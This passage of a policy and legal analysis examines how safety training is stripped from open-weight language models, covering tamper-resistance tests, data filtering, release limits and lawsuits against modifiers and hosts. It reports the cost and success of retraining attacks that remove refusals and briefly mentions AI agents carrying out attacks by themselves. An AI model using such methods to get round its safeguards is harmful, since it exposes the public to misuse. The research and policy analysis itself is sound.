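These figures are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, attacks and scoring. A defence that keeps 90% of refusals in its inventors' tests may do much worse against someone who is trying to break it.

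### The test of 21 models

Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, built *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a common test of tamper resistance. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had published defences, including TAR. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. That limit excludes attacks that leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful.

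The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the highest score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks without seriously damaging the model.

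The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among the most popular with open weights. But they had at most eight billion parameters, while the largest open models have trillions. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, and showed no sign that size alone helps.

One of the unaltered models, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so stripping it makes less difference.

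### Hiding knowledge and never teaching it

The Waterloo study covered defences that make a model refuse. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain the explanation, in which case a modifier only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, the modifier has to teach it, which requires suitable training material and enough expertise to choose it.

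Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, but so far it has mostly hidden the knowledge. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, an established unlearning method called RMU cut the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but retraining brought it back to 64.9% on average.

Filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This review used less than 1%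 of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid a rival defence. A company that adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose, such as booking dental appointments, is therefore unlikely to make it more dangerous in this respect.

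Retraining for 10,000 steps takes little computation. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely cost at $200. The retraining used about 1/1,800 of the computation that went into training the model. A modifier could use about 600 times as much before reaching the threshold in the EU's guidelines, which is one-third of the original training computation.

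Getting the data is probably the more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biological, chemical and cybersecurity material used in such tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that text with real weapons information would be harder to obtain. But nobody has measured how much of this data an attacker would need.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no model resisted retraining combined with the abstracts. Casper's comment in a University of Oxford statement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" is therefore too strong.

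Filtering works for facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as laboratory techniques, but it does little about behaviour that needs no rare knowledge. Any model that can write fluent letters can write one that tricks a pensioner into sending money, so a developer can't use filtering to remove a model's ability to help with fraud. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that were weak for their size, so they don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

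### What legitimate users lose

A company that hosts a model can relax its refusals for a customer it has checked, but it can't give that customer knowledge the model lacks. A virologist working on a vaccine would get the same poor answers as a terrorist from a model trained on filtered data. A crude filter would also remove many harmless papers that happen to mention pathogens.

If a model's training data has been filtered, an expert can still give it the papers she needs, since it can use what it reads. An attacker could do the same, but a novice wouldn't know which papers are relevant or whether the answer makes sense. Filtering therefore probably hinders experts less than the novices it is meant to stop. It hinders students more than experts, as well as scientists in neighbouring fields who don't yet know what to look for.

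### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot similarly removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

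Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the company still released a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one.

This is only weak evidence against filtering, because Moonshot seems to have acted only after the base model was trained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as having the same base as Kimi K3 and differing mainly in its later training. If so, the new model started with whatever Kimi K3's base had learned about hacking from its original data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the beginning.

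Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and customers pay for models that are good at programming. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, makes the same point about chemistry, arguing that a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. Developers can withhold particular recipes, but withholding the general skill would make the model less useful.

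Moonshot still had a good reason to try, since refusals had done little to prevent misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Someone modifying the model would have had few refusals to remove, whereas the missing 9.5 points affect everyone until someone restores them through training.

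### Limits on release

The surest way to stop people from altering weights is not to publish them. Short of that, a developer can delay releasing the weights while it tests them, as Z.ai did for two weeks, give them only to people it has approved, or let outsiders use the model through its own servers.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three levels of access. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, whose weights would stay private. Public bodies would assign each model to a level. Developers would keep control of the hosted models, and computer-crime law would become useful again because anyone trying to remove those models' safety training would have to break into someone else's computer.

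Toh and Jain accept that open weights have real benefits, including private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent checks on a developer's claims. They would keep open access for weaker models but give the narrowest access, or a provisional place in a stricter level, to models whose safeguards people can remove. Judging by the Waterloo results, this rule would cover every model tested, including some too small to help a criminal much. The rule would make more sense if it applied only to models with dangerous abilities.

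Limited release can also fail if the model leaks, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. One laboratory's limits also don't stop another laboratory from publishing a similar model.

### The same points compared

| | Hardened refusals | Filtered training data | Limited release | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it stops | People with little skill or patience | People who lack expert material | People the developer turns away | Identifiable people with something to lose |
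| When it acts | When someone tampers | Before release | Before anyone gets the weights | Usually after stripping or harm, though fear of a case can act earlier |
| Cost to the wrongdoer | Computing time and repeated attempts | Finding and preparing suitable data | Getting a leaked copy or using another model | Damages, fines or prison, if someone brings a case |
| Copies already released | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can remove some hosted copies |
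| Other countries | Works the same everywhere | Works the same everywhere | Works while the developer keeps control | Depends on local law and cooperation |
| Burden on lawful research | Lost ability and more mistaken refusals | Missing knowledge for everyone | Permission and less privacy | Legal risk, even for some good-faith testing |

Only one person has to defeat a technical defence, a weakness the table doesn't show. If removing the safety training from a well-protected model cost $20,000, nearly all of today's modifiers would be deterred, but once one of them paid and posted the result, everyone else could get it free. The law applies again to each person who reposts the file. Technical defences are therefore better suited to preventing or delaying the first copy, and the law to slowing its spread.

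Individuals who modify models currently face little legal risk. If one modifier in a thousand had to pay $100,000, the average cost would be $100 each, about half the estimated price of the retraining in the Deep Ignorance tests. Few hobbyists make this calculation, and some would stop at the first letter from a lawyer. For a company that sells access to a modified model under its own name, a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the same $100,000 would mean an average cost of $10,000, before legal fees and lost customers.

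A technical defence that makes a model perform worse affects every user, including the great majority who never wanted to alter it, while a legal ban mostly affects people who want to alter it, particularly academic researchers who work under their own names.

Technical safeguards have an advantage over legal deterrence across borders, because a model whose training data was filtered lacks the removed knowledge everywhere, including in countries whose courts ignore American judgments. But developers must first be persuaded to filter the data, and the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which legislators in America and Europe can influence only through access to the American and European markets.

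### Test results as evidence in court

Measurements of tamper resistance could become evidence in several of the claims already discussed. They would help least under American anti-circumvention law, because anyone could still read the weights even if nobody could remove the model's refusals. They would matter more if a court treated the technical defence as a control on alteration, because a defence that fails routine tests hardly restricts alteration.

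Test results matter more when an injured person argues that the developer could have released something safer. Maria, the patient hurt by ransomware, would get little help from TAR, because the developer could point to the mathematics score of 4.8%. Filtering is a more plausible alternative because it was cheap and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. But her injury came from hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still highly capable after Moonshot removed material. She would have to show that her attacker couldn't have written his program with a model like that. Someone injured with a biological weapon would have a better argument, although a developer could fairly reply that nobody has shown filtering works on a large commercial model.

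The evidence on foreseeability is much clearer. Tamirisa and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might breach their duty of reasonable care if people could easily adapt their models to cause serious harm. After the Waterloo study, no informed developer can say that it expected ordinary refusal training to withstand tampering.

Courts would need to know what a tamper-resistance test result means. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened. A developer could similarly specify the attacks, number of attempts and computing budget that its model can withstand. *TamperTest*, another testing system, tracks a model's behaviour throughout retraining and sums up its resistance in a single number. A judge would find that convenient, but the number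 would cover only the attacks that the testers had tried.

Not testing tamper resistance is hardly safer for developers than testing it, because the weakness is public knowledge and the omission could look careless. Developers may still worry that testing creates evidence against them, since a claimant could obtain a report showing that the model's refusals disappeared after ten minutes of tampering.

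### What weak safeguards can still do

Supporters of imperfect defences reply that few people are determined attackers. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this argument in a much weaker test, with little training and only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned for that test, cut the harm score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. It failed against the full-strength test. A defence like this could protect a business whose training data happens to include a few harmful examples.

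Tamper resistance is less effective against casual wrongdoers, who don't need to remove safety training themselves. They can download one of the thousands of stripped models that other people have posted as easily as the original. Weak safeguards would deter them only if these ready-made copies were harder to find, which depends on hosting sites and on whoever can make those sites act.

Safeguards can also help to prove intent. Innocent retraining sometimes erodes refusals, so a modifier can claim to have removed them by accident. That claim is much less believable if the original model's safeguards reliably survive ordinary retraining. But removing refusals deliberately doesn't prove an intent to help criminals. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, removes them for political reasons, for example.

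Restoring filtered knowledge is stronger evidence of a person's purpose than removing refusals. Someone who removes refusals in general may want the model for fiction or security work, while someone who spends weeks collecting papers on how pathogens spread and trains a model on them has a particular subject in mind. A vaccine laboratory might do the same, so prosecutors would still have to look at who the modifier was working with and what they did with the model afterwards.

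## Who could bring a case, against whom, and with what proof

Whatever someone's purpose in modifying a model, a case against them needs a plaintiff with the right to sue, a reason to spend the money and enough evidence to win. No court appears to have ruled against anyone for removing a language model's safety training. The closest precedent is San Francisco's suit against nudification websites that use altered open models.

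### Why developers rarely sue

A developer can sue for breach of its licence, and for copyright infringement if it owns a copyright in the weights. Its best defendant is a company that sells access to the modified model, or a person whose identity is known and who clicked to accept the licence terms before removing the safety training. Even if the developer wins, it will probably get only an order to take down some copies, and an American case that reaches trial can cost millions of dollars.

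Suing also carries risks for the developer. The modifier's lawyers could demand its internal safety tests, and a judge could rule that the developer does not own its weights, which would weaken its position against every other user.

A suit would also bring bad publicity. It would draw attention to how easily people can remove the safeguards, and it would annoy the programmers whose goodwill is one reason for publishing weights. The Irish Times reported that when the Financial Times asked about its stripped models, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and Meta declined to comment. Google was describing an engineering problem rather than a legal wrong, and it had already released Gemma 4 under a licence that allows stripping.

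Chinese laboratories have even less reason to sue in the United States. Z.ai promised to publish the weights of GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. If GLM-5.3 has the same licence, an American company may remove the model's safety training and sell access to it. To sue, Z.ai would have to open its files to American lawyers for a weak claim that would mainly benefit the American public.

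Sending a letter, as Meta did to the Heretic project, costs much less than suing. Developers will probably keep sending letters to people they can identify and take no action against the rest.

### Injured people and people shown in fake images

Someone like Maria, the patient hurt by ransomware, clearly has the right to sue for her injury and a strong reason to do so. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, so she might pay nothing in advance. But a lawyer paid this way needs a defendant with money or insurance, which excludes most hobbyists. The most likely defendant is a company that sold the attacker access to the model.

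Women have brought a proposed class action in California over sexual deepfakes that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, made of them. A judge let them sue under pseudonyms, which removes one deterrent to suing over such pictures (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Another ruling refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Two prominent law firms have asked to lead litigation over AI-generated child abuse images (O'Brien, 2026, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Grok's maker attracts lawyers because it has a known address, plenty of money and its own records of what the chatbot produced, while a person who anonymously posts an image model stripped of its safety training offers a claimant none of these.

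A person shown in a fake nude can sue under a California statute on sexual deepfakes. A federal statute on intimate images allows a victim to recover $150,000 without proof of loss, plus legal fees, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers fakes. Both laws mainly apply to the person who discloses the picture, often a classmate or former partner. A court in southern Spain gave 15 pupils a year's probation for circulating fake nudes of girls at their school, but the website they had used was still easy to find, Fortune (2024) reported.

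Campaign groups can sometimes sue too. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court held in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the defendant's conduct. Four non-profits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint opens with attacks that AI agents carried out by themselves, not with stripped models. A child-safety group could try a similar claim against a company that sells access to a stripped model, but it could win only a court order and perhaps the return of money, not damages.

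### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

Public officials can sue without having been harmed themselves. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's elected city attorney, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudification sites. His office did not yet know who owned many of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). In American courts, a claimant can sue unknown people as "Does" and add their names later. By March 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) named five companies and five individuals, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Spain and China, and kept 50 Does as placeholders.

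Chiu relied on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". A business that breaks almost any other law also breaks this one, so he could use state and federal laws on intimate images. Against six defendants whose sites allegedly generated nude images of children, he added laws on obscenity and child abuse images. He also accused the operators of aiding their users. This approach avoided a problem that stops most victims. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Chiu says victims find it "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images".

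The complaint seeks $2,500 for each violation, an order closing the sites, and an order requiring domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login services to stop helping the defendants. An American payment company will obey a California judge even if an operator abroad does not.

The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that Briver, a New Mexico company, had accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. That equals the penalty for only 40 violations, although the sites in the case together received hundreds of millions of visits in a year. The closures mattered more than the payment. Some registrars cooperated during the investigation, and by June 2025 ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

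Chiu told Mantzarlis that the number had risen to 11 by February 2026. The city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang of Illinois. It expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three more.

None of these outcomes tested the city's legal arguments. Before settling, Tang claimed immunity as an online service and said that his tool was protected speech, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts warned the litigation could lead to wider First Amendment challenges.

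The suit is a good model for action against sellers but not against modifiers, because every named defendant allegedly ran a website and none was sued merely for altering or posting a model. A claim over text would also be harder. Chiu could rely on specific laws about sexual images, but no California law specifically forbids selling access to a language model that never refuses. An official would have to show that the seller aided a crime, or persuade a judge that the business was "unfair", a much vaguer standard.

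Chiu has since turned to larger companies. In July 2026 he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

### Other public enforcers

California's attorney general and district attorneys can bring the same kind of claim, and the Texas attorney general can enforce that state's ban on AI systems intended for certain criminal purposes. These offices don't need to make a profit on a case, but they have limited staff and most of their leaders face elections. They are therefore more likely to bring a case over fake nudes of schoolchildren than one over malware that somebody might write.

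The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FTC's case against a company whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it heavily. A seller of unrestricted models who ignores obvious crime is in a somewhat similar position, although far more of their customers may be honest.

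The FTC currently seems unlikely to bring that case. In December 2025, according to Consilium Law, it cancelled an order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews, calling the ban an "unjustified burden on innovation". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that companies that fine-tune other people's models could face enforcement under a policy the agency proposed in 2026. That policy concerns accuracy, however, not refusals. The FTC would have an easier case against a seller that lied about its safeguards. It would normally seek an order against the practice, because the Supreme Court's decision in AMG Capital v. FTC (2021) cut back its power to recover customers' money.

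In the EU, anyone, including a victim, can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to a national authority at almost no cost, but the authority decides whether to act. It would most likely target large developers, commercial sellers and hosts, because it can fine these companies or restrict their business in Europe.

Prosecutors can search homes, seize equipment and seek prison sentences, but they must prove more than anyone else who could bring a case. They usually pursue end users, whose devices may hold both the harmful material and the evidence of who made it. They can also seize a website without extraditing its owner. In September 2026, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Florida's attorney general has also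 pursued an AI company for allegedly aiding a university shooting, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *FTC Marketing, Florida Criminal Liability*. A conviction on that theory would worry anyone who sells access to a model whose safety training has been removed.

### Copyright notices to hosts

Claimants often approach hosts because hosts are few and can remove a file in minutes. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a host avoids damages for a user's infringing upload if it removes the file promptly after a valid notice and meets other conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The sender must identify the work and the file, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, after which Hugging Face gives the sender 14 US business days to sue before it may restore the file, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown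 and Counter-Notification Process*.

This procedure can work even if copyright doesn't protect weights. The host has little reason to investigate ownership, because removing the file is safer. An uploader who objects must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and many anonymous modifiers would rather lose the file. A developer who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages, but one with an arguable claim to its weights probably runs little risk.

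Takedown notices work less well against software. In October 2020 the American record industry's trade association asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, alleging that it bypassed YouTube's protections. GitHub removed it, then restored it within a month and promised that experts would review later circumvention claims. A notice calling Heretic a circumvention tool should get the same scrutiny, and its legal basis would be weak.

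### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects American hosts from most other claims. It bars treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. A federal appeals court held in Zeran v. America Online (1997) that this protection applies even if the victim has complained. Maria therefore probably couldn't sue Hugging Face for negligently hosting the model her attacker downloaded. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so copyright needs its own notice system.

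Section 230 also mentions users, so some individual distributors could rely on it. In Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had reposted another person's article. Someone who reposts a model that another person stripped of its safety training could make the same argument, and someone who only compresses the model perhaps could too. The person who modified the model could not, because they helped create the altered file. The Ninth Circuit held in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008) that a website has no immunity for unlawful content it helped develop.

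A company that sells answers from a model stripped of its safety training also has a weak defense under Section 230. It could argue that the customer supplied the request, but its own system generated the reply. Appeals courts have not yet settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it does. Hosts must accept reports electronically, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A host must normally give the uploader its reasons for removing something. Hetzner, a German hosting company, says it informs the customer when it learns of illegal content. Authorities can order a host to remove an item or supply information about a user,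 and Cloudflare gives a dedicated address for these orders in *EU Digital Services Act*.

These duties help only if the material is illegal. A generator built to make child abuse images may well be illegal, depending on the country, but a general language model without refusals usually isn't. A report that such a model answers questions about explosives therefore doesn't oblige the host to remove it. The Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

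The EU may test these rules on Hugging Face. The non-profit AI Forensics reports in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that in July 2026 it asked nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site to make a clothed woman topless, and seven did. The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to Brandstätter's *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). The Next Web reports concern that the EU's ban on nudification apps will miss tools like these, which people can use without an app.

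### What Hugging Face and GitHub allow

Hosts can also remove content that the law lets them keep. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Users must also reduce the risk that an upload could generate child exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas labels this a rule for Australian users. The company can delete files and close accounts.

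The fact that a stripped model will often write malware doesn't mean that somebody designed it to do so. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page of conditions, and an unrestricted Kimi K3.1. Other people were also still advertising models for offensive uses. One model's creators said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about the difference in treatment.

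If the site removed the model because of its name, an uploader can avoid the rule by choosing a less conspicuous one. A policy based on how models are advertised still has some value because it makes the most dangerous models harder for criminals to find. It is also easy to apply, which matters to a site with more than three million public models.

GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns. It said it allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security workers. Heretic falls well within what this policy allows.

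Political pressure may change these policies sooner than lawsuits do. In July the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face that raised "serious concerns" about its protection of women and children. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face also gives the site a much richer owner with more to lose. Better detection looks feasible for images, since AI Forensics built a prototype in August that automatically found tools on the site that can make fake nudes. Dangerous language models are harder to detect because criminals and security testers use the same ability.

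### Abliteration as a defendant

In theory, the start-up Abliteration is the easiest defendant to sue. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company is based in Palo Alto, California, and sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety training removed. Its page *abliterated-model* lists a price of about $5 per million tokens. An American court could order the company to pay or to stop, and it could stop by changing its own system.

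No lawsuit, prosecution or regulatory action against the company was publicly known by early December. One reason is that its models produce only text, so the laws on abuse images and fake nudes mostly don't apply. Z.ai may also have given the company all the permission it needs. Nobody has publicly connected the company's service to an injury, and Wright notes that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

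The company could point out in its defence that it has kept two kinds of refusal and lets customers add their own rules. Its co-founder says it wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A claimant would concentrate on the company's customers. According to Fame Systems, the company doesn't require standard identity checks, which it considers a poor way to tell legitimate users from abusive ones. A passport scan doesn't reveal a person's plans, but it would make customers easier to trace after a crime.

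### Showing that one model comes from another

A developer that sues over a stripped model must prove that it came from the developer's own. This is usually easy, because modifiers name the original model to attract users. If they don't, an expert can compare the weights. One common measure treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

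The top line multiplies each pair of matching weights and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. Suppose three weights in the original are 2, −1 and 3, and stripping changes them to 2.1, −1 and 2.9. The similarity is 0.999, where 1 means the same pattern. An unrelated model with weights −1, 3 and 2 scores 0.07 against the original. Across billions of weights, a high score is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

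Compression rounds the weights but normally leaves them recognisable. A more careful modifier could rearrange parts of the network so that its weights no longer line up with the original's, without changing the model's behaviour. An expert can try to match the parts again or measure features that rearrangement doesn't change. Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd answer to an odd question, keeping both secret. The fingerprint is useful against a hosted service, whose weights outsiders can't see, but later training may weaken it.

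Proof of origin doesn't show who removed the model's safety training or what terms that person accepted. The claimant also has to show that the altered model no longer refuses requests that the original refuses, ideally by giving both models the same requests many times under the same settings. Investigators should save the file and its hash, a short code that identifies an exact copy, before they contact the uploader, who might delete it.

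### Finding an anonymous uploader

A host may have an uploader's email address, IP address and payment details. A copyright claimant can ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena for this information under section 512(h) without first filing a lawsuit. Other claimants normally have to sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and ask the judge to allow a subpoena. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many American courts follow Dendrite v. Doe (2001), where a New Jersey court required the claimant to try to notify the anonymous person and to produce evidence supporting the claim. A developer with a doubtful case could therefore fail before it learns who the uploader is.

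Businesses are easier to trace than people who give models away. According to the San Francisco City Attorney, customers of the nudification sites could sign in through Google, Apple or Discord and pay through services such as PayPal. Someone releasing a free model needs only a throwaway email address and a service that hides their location.

### Linking a model to an injury

An injured person has the hardest case to prove, because malicious code rarely shows which model wrote it. The best evidence is usually on the attacker's computer, which police may seize but a private claimant may never see.

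A hosted service could in principle provide its own records as evidence. By default, though, Abliteration keeps only operational data such as token counts, timestamps and error codes, not prompts or answers. Those records might prove that a customer used the service an hour before an attack, but not that he asked for ransomware. The policy protects honest customers' privacy, but it also leaves the company without evidence that could have cleared it.

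The number of candidates adds to the difficulty. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The count also includes models whose developers released them without safety training, such as the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded on the list.

Maria might ask a court to divide liability among the suppliers. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made it, and the California Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market share. The argument would probably fail here because stripped models differ greatly in ability, unlike the drug, which was the same whoever made it. Download counts also don't measure market share.

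### Defendants and copies abroad

An American state court can hear a case against a foreigner only if the person has enough connection with the state. In California, for example, paid sales to residents are much better evidence of this than a free upload that anyone can download. The claimant must also deliver the court papers to the defendant. San Francisco was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu, who lives in China, at least eleven months after naming him. If a foreign defendant does not appear, the court can enter a default judgment, but the claimant may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce it.

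Models that one site removes also tend to reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and users then put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five models that carried malware, but a copy of one was still live on another service, Ollama. A claimant can search for exact copies using a model's hash, but compressing the model changes the hash. The claimant must also send a separate notice to each new host, and these notices don't reach copies on private computers.

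### Legal routes against the four actors

The ratings below assume current law and a general-purpose language model with its safety training removed, except in the row on sexual images. "Plausible" means that a claimant or prosecutor with good evidence could win. "Doubtful" means that a serious legal obstacle remains, and "closed" means that the claim should fail even with good evidence.

| Route | Toolmaker | Modifier | Distributor | End user |
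|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in weights | Doubtful: needs infringing users and intent to cause infringement | Doubtful: ownership is uncertain and most licences allow stripping | Doubtful: same obstacles | Doubtful: same obstacles |
| Breach of licence | Doubtful: may never have accepted the terms | Plausible under Llama 4's terms; closed under permissive licences that the modifier follows | Doubtful: may never have accepted the terms | Doubtful: may never have accepted the terms |
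| Anti-circumvention law | Closed: refusals don't control access to the weights | Closed: same reason | Closed: same reason | Closed: bypasses no lock |
| Unauthorised access | Closed: enters nobody's computer | Closed: works on their own machine | Closed: enters nobody's computer | Plausible if they use the model to break in |
| Supplying hacking tools | Doubtful: stripping software doesn't itself attack computers | Plausible in Britain and the EU with proof of criminal purpose | Plausible in Britain with intent or belief that an attack is likely | Closed if they supply nothing; the attack is a separate offence |
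| Sexual-image laws | Doubtful unless they built the tool for such images | Plausible in Britain if they adapted an image model for that use | Plausible in Britain, and against some services in the US and EU | Plausible for making or sharing illegal images |
| Weapons, terrorism and aiding offences | Doubtful: too remote from a particular crime | Doubtful without intent or knowledge of a crime | Doubtful for a public upload; plausible for knowing help to an offender | Plausible: commits the main crime |
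| Negligence | Doubtful: remote, with many lawful uses | Doubtful: hard to prove that this model caused the injury | Plausible against a seller; doubtful against a US host because of Section 230 | Plausible, if the victim can find them and they can pay |
| Product liability | Doubtful: free hobby software usually falls outside it | Doubtful for hobbyists; plausible for businesses | Plausible against a commercial seller, especially under the new EU rules | Closed: supplies no product |
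| AI regulation | Closed: supplies no model | Doubtful: far below the size thresholds, and Texas requires a banned aim | Doubtful: few duties concern refusals | Doubtful: few duties apply to private users |
| Consumer-protection and unfair-competition law | Doubtful: free software may not be a business practice | Doubtful: same reason | Plausible against a seller that deceives customers or aids crime | Closed for private use: no business practice |
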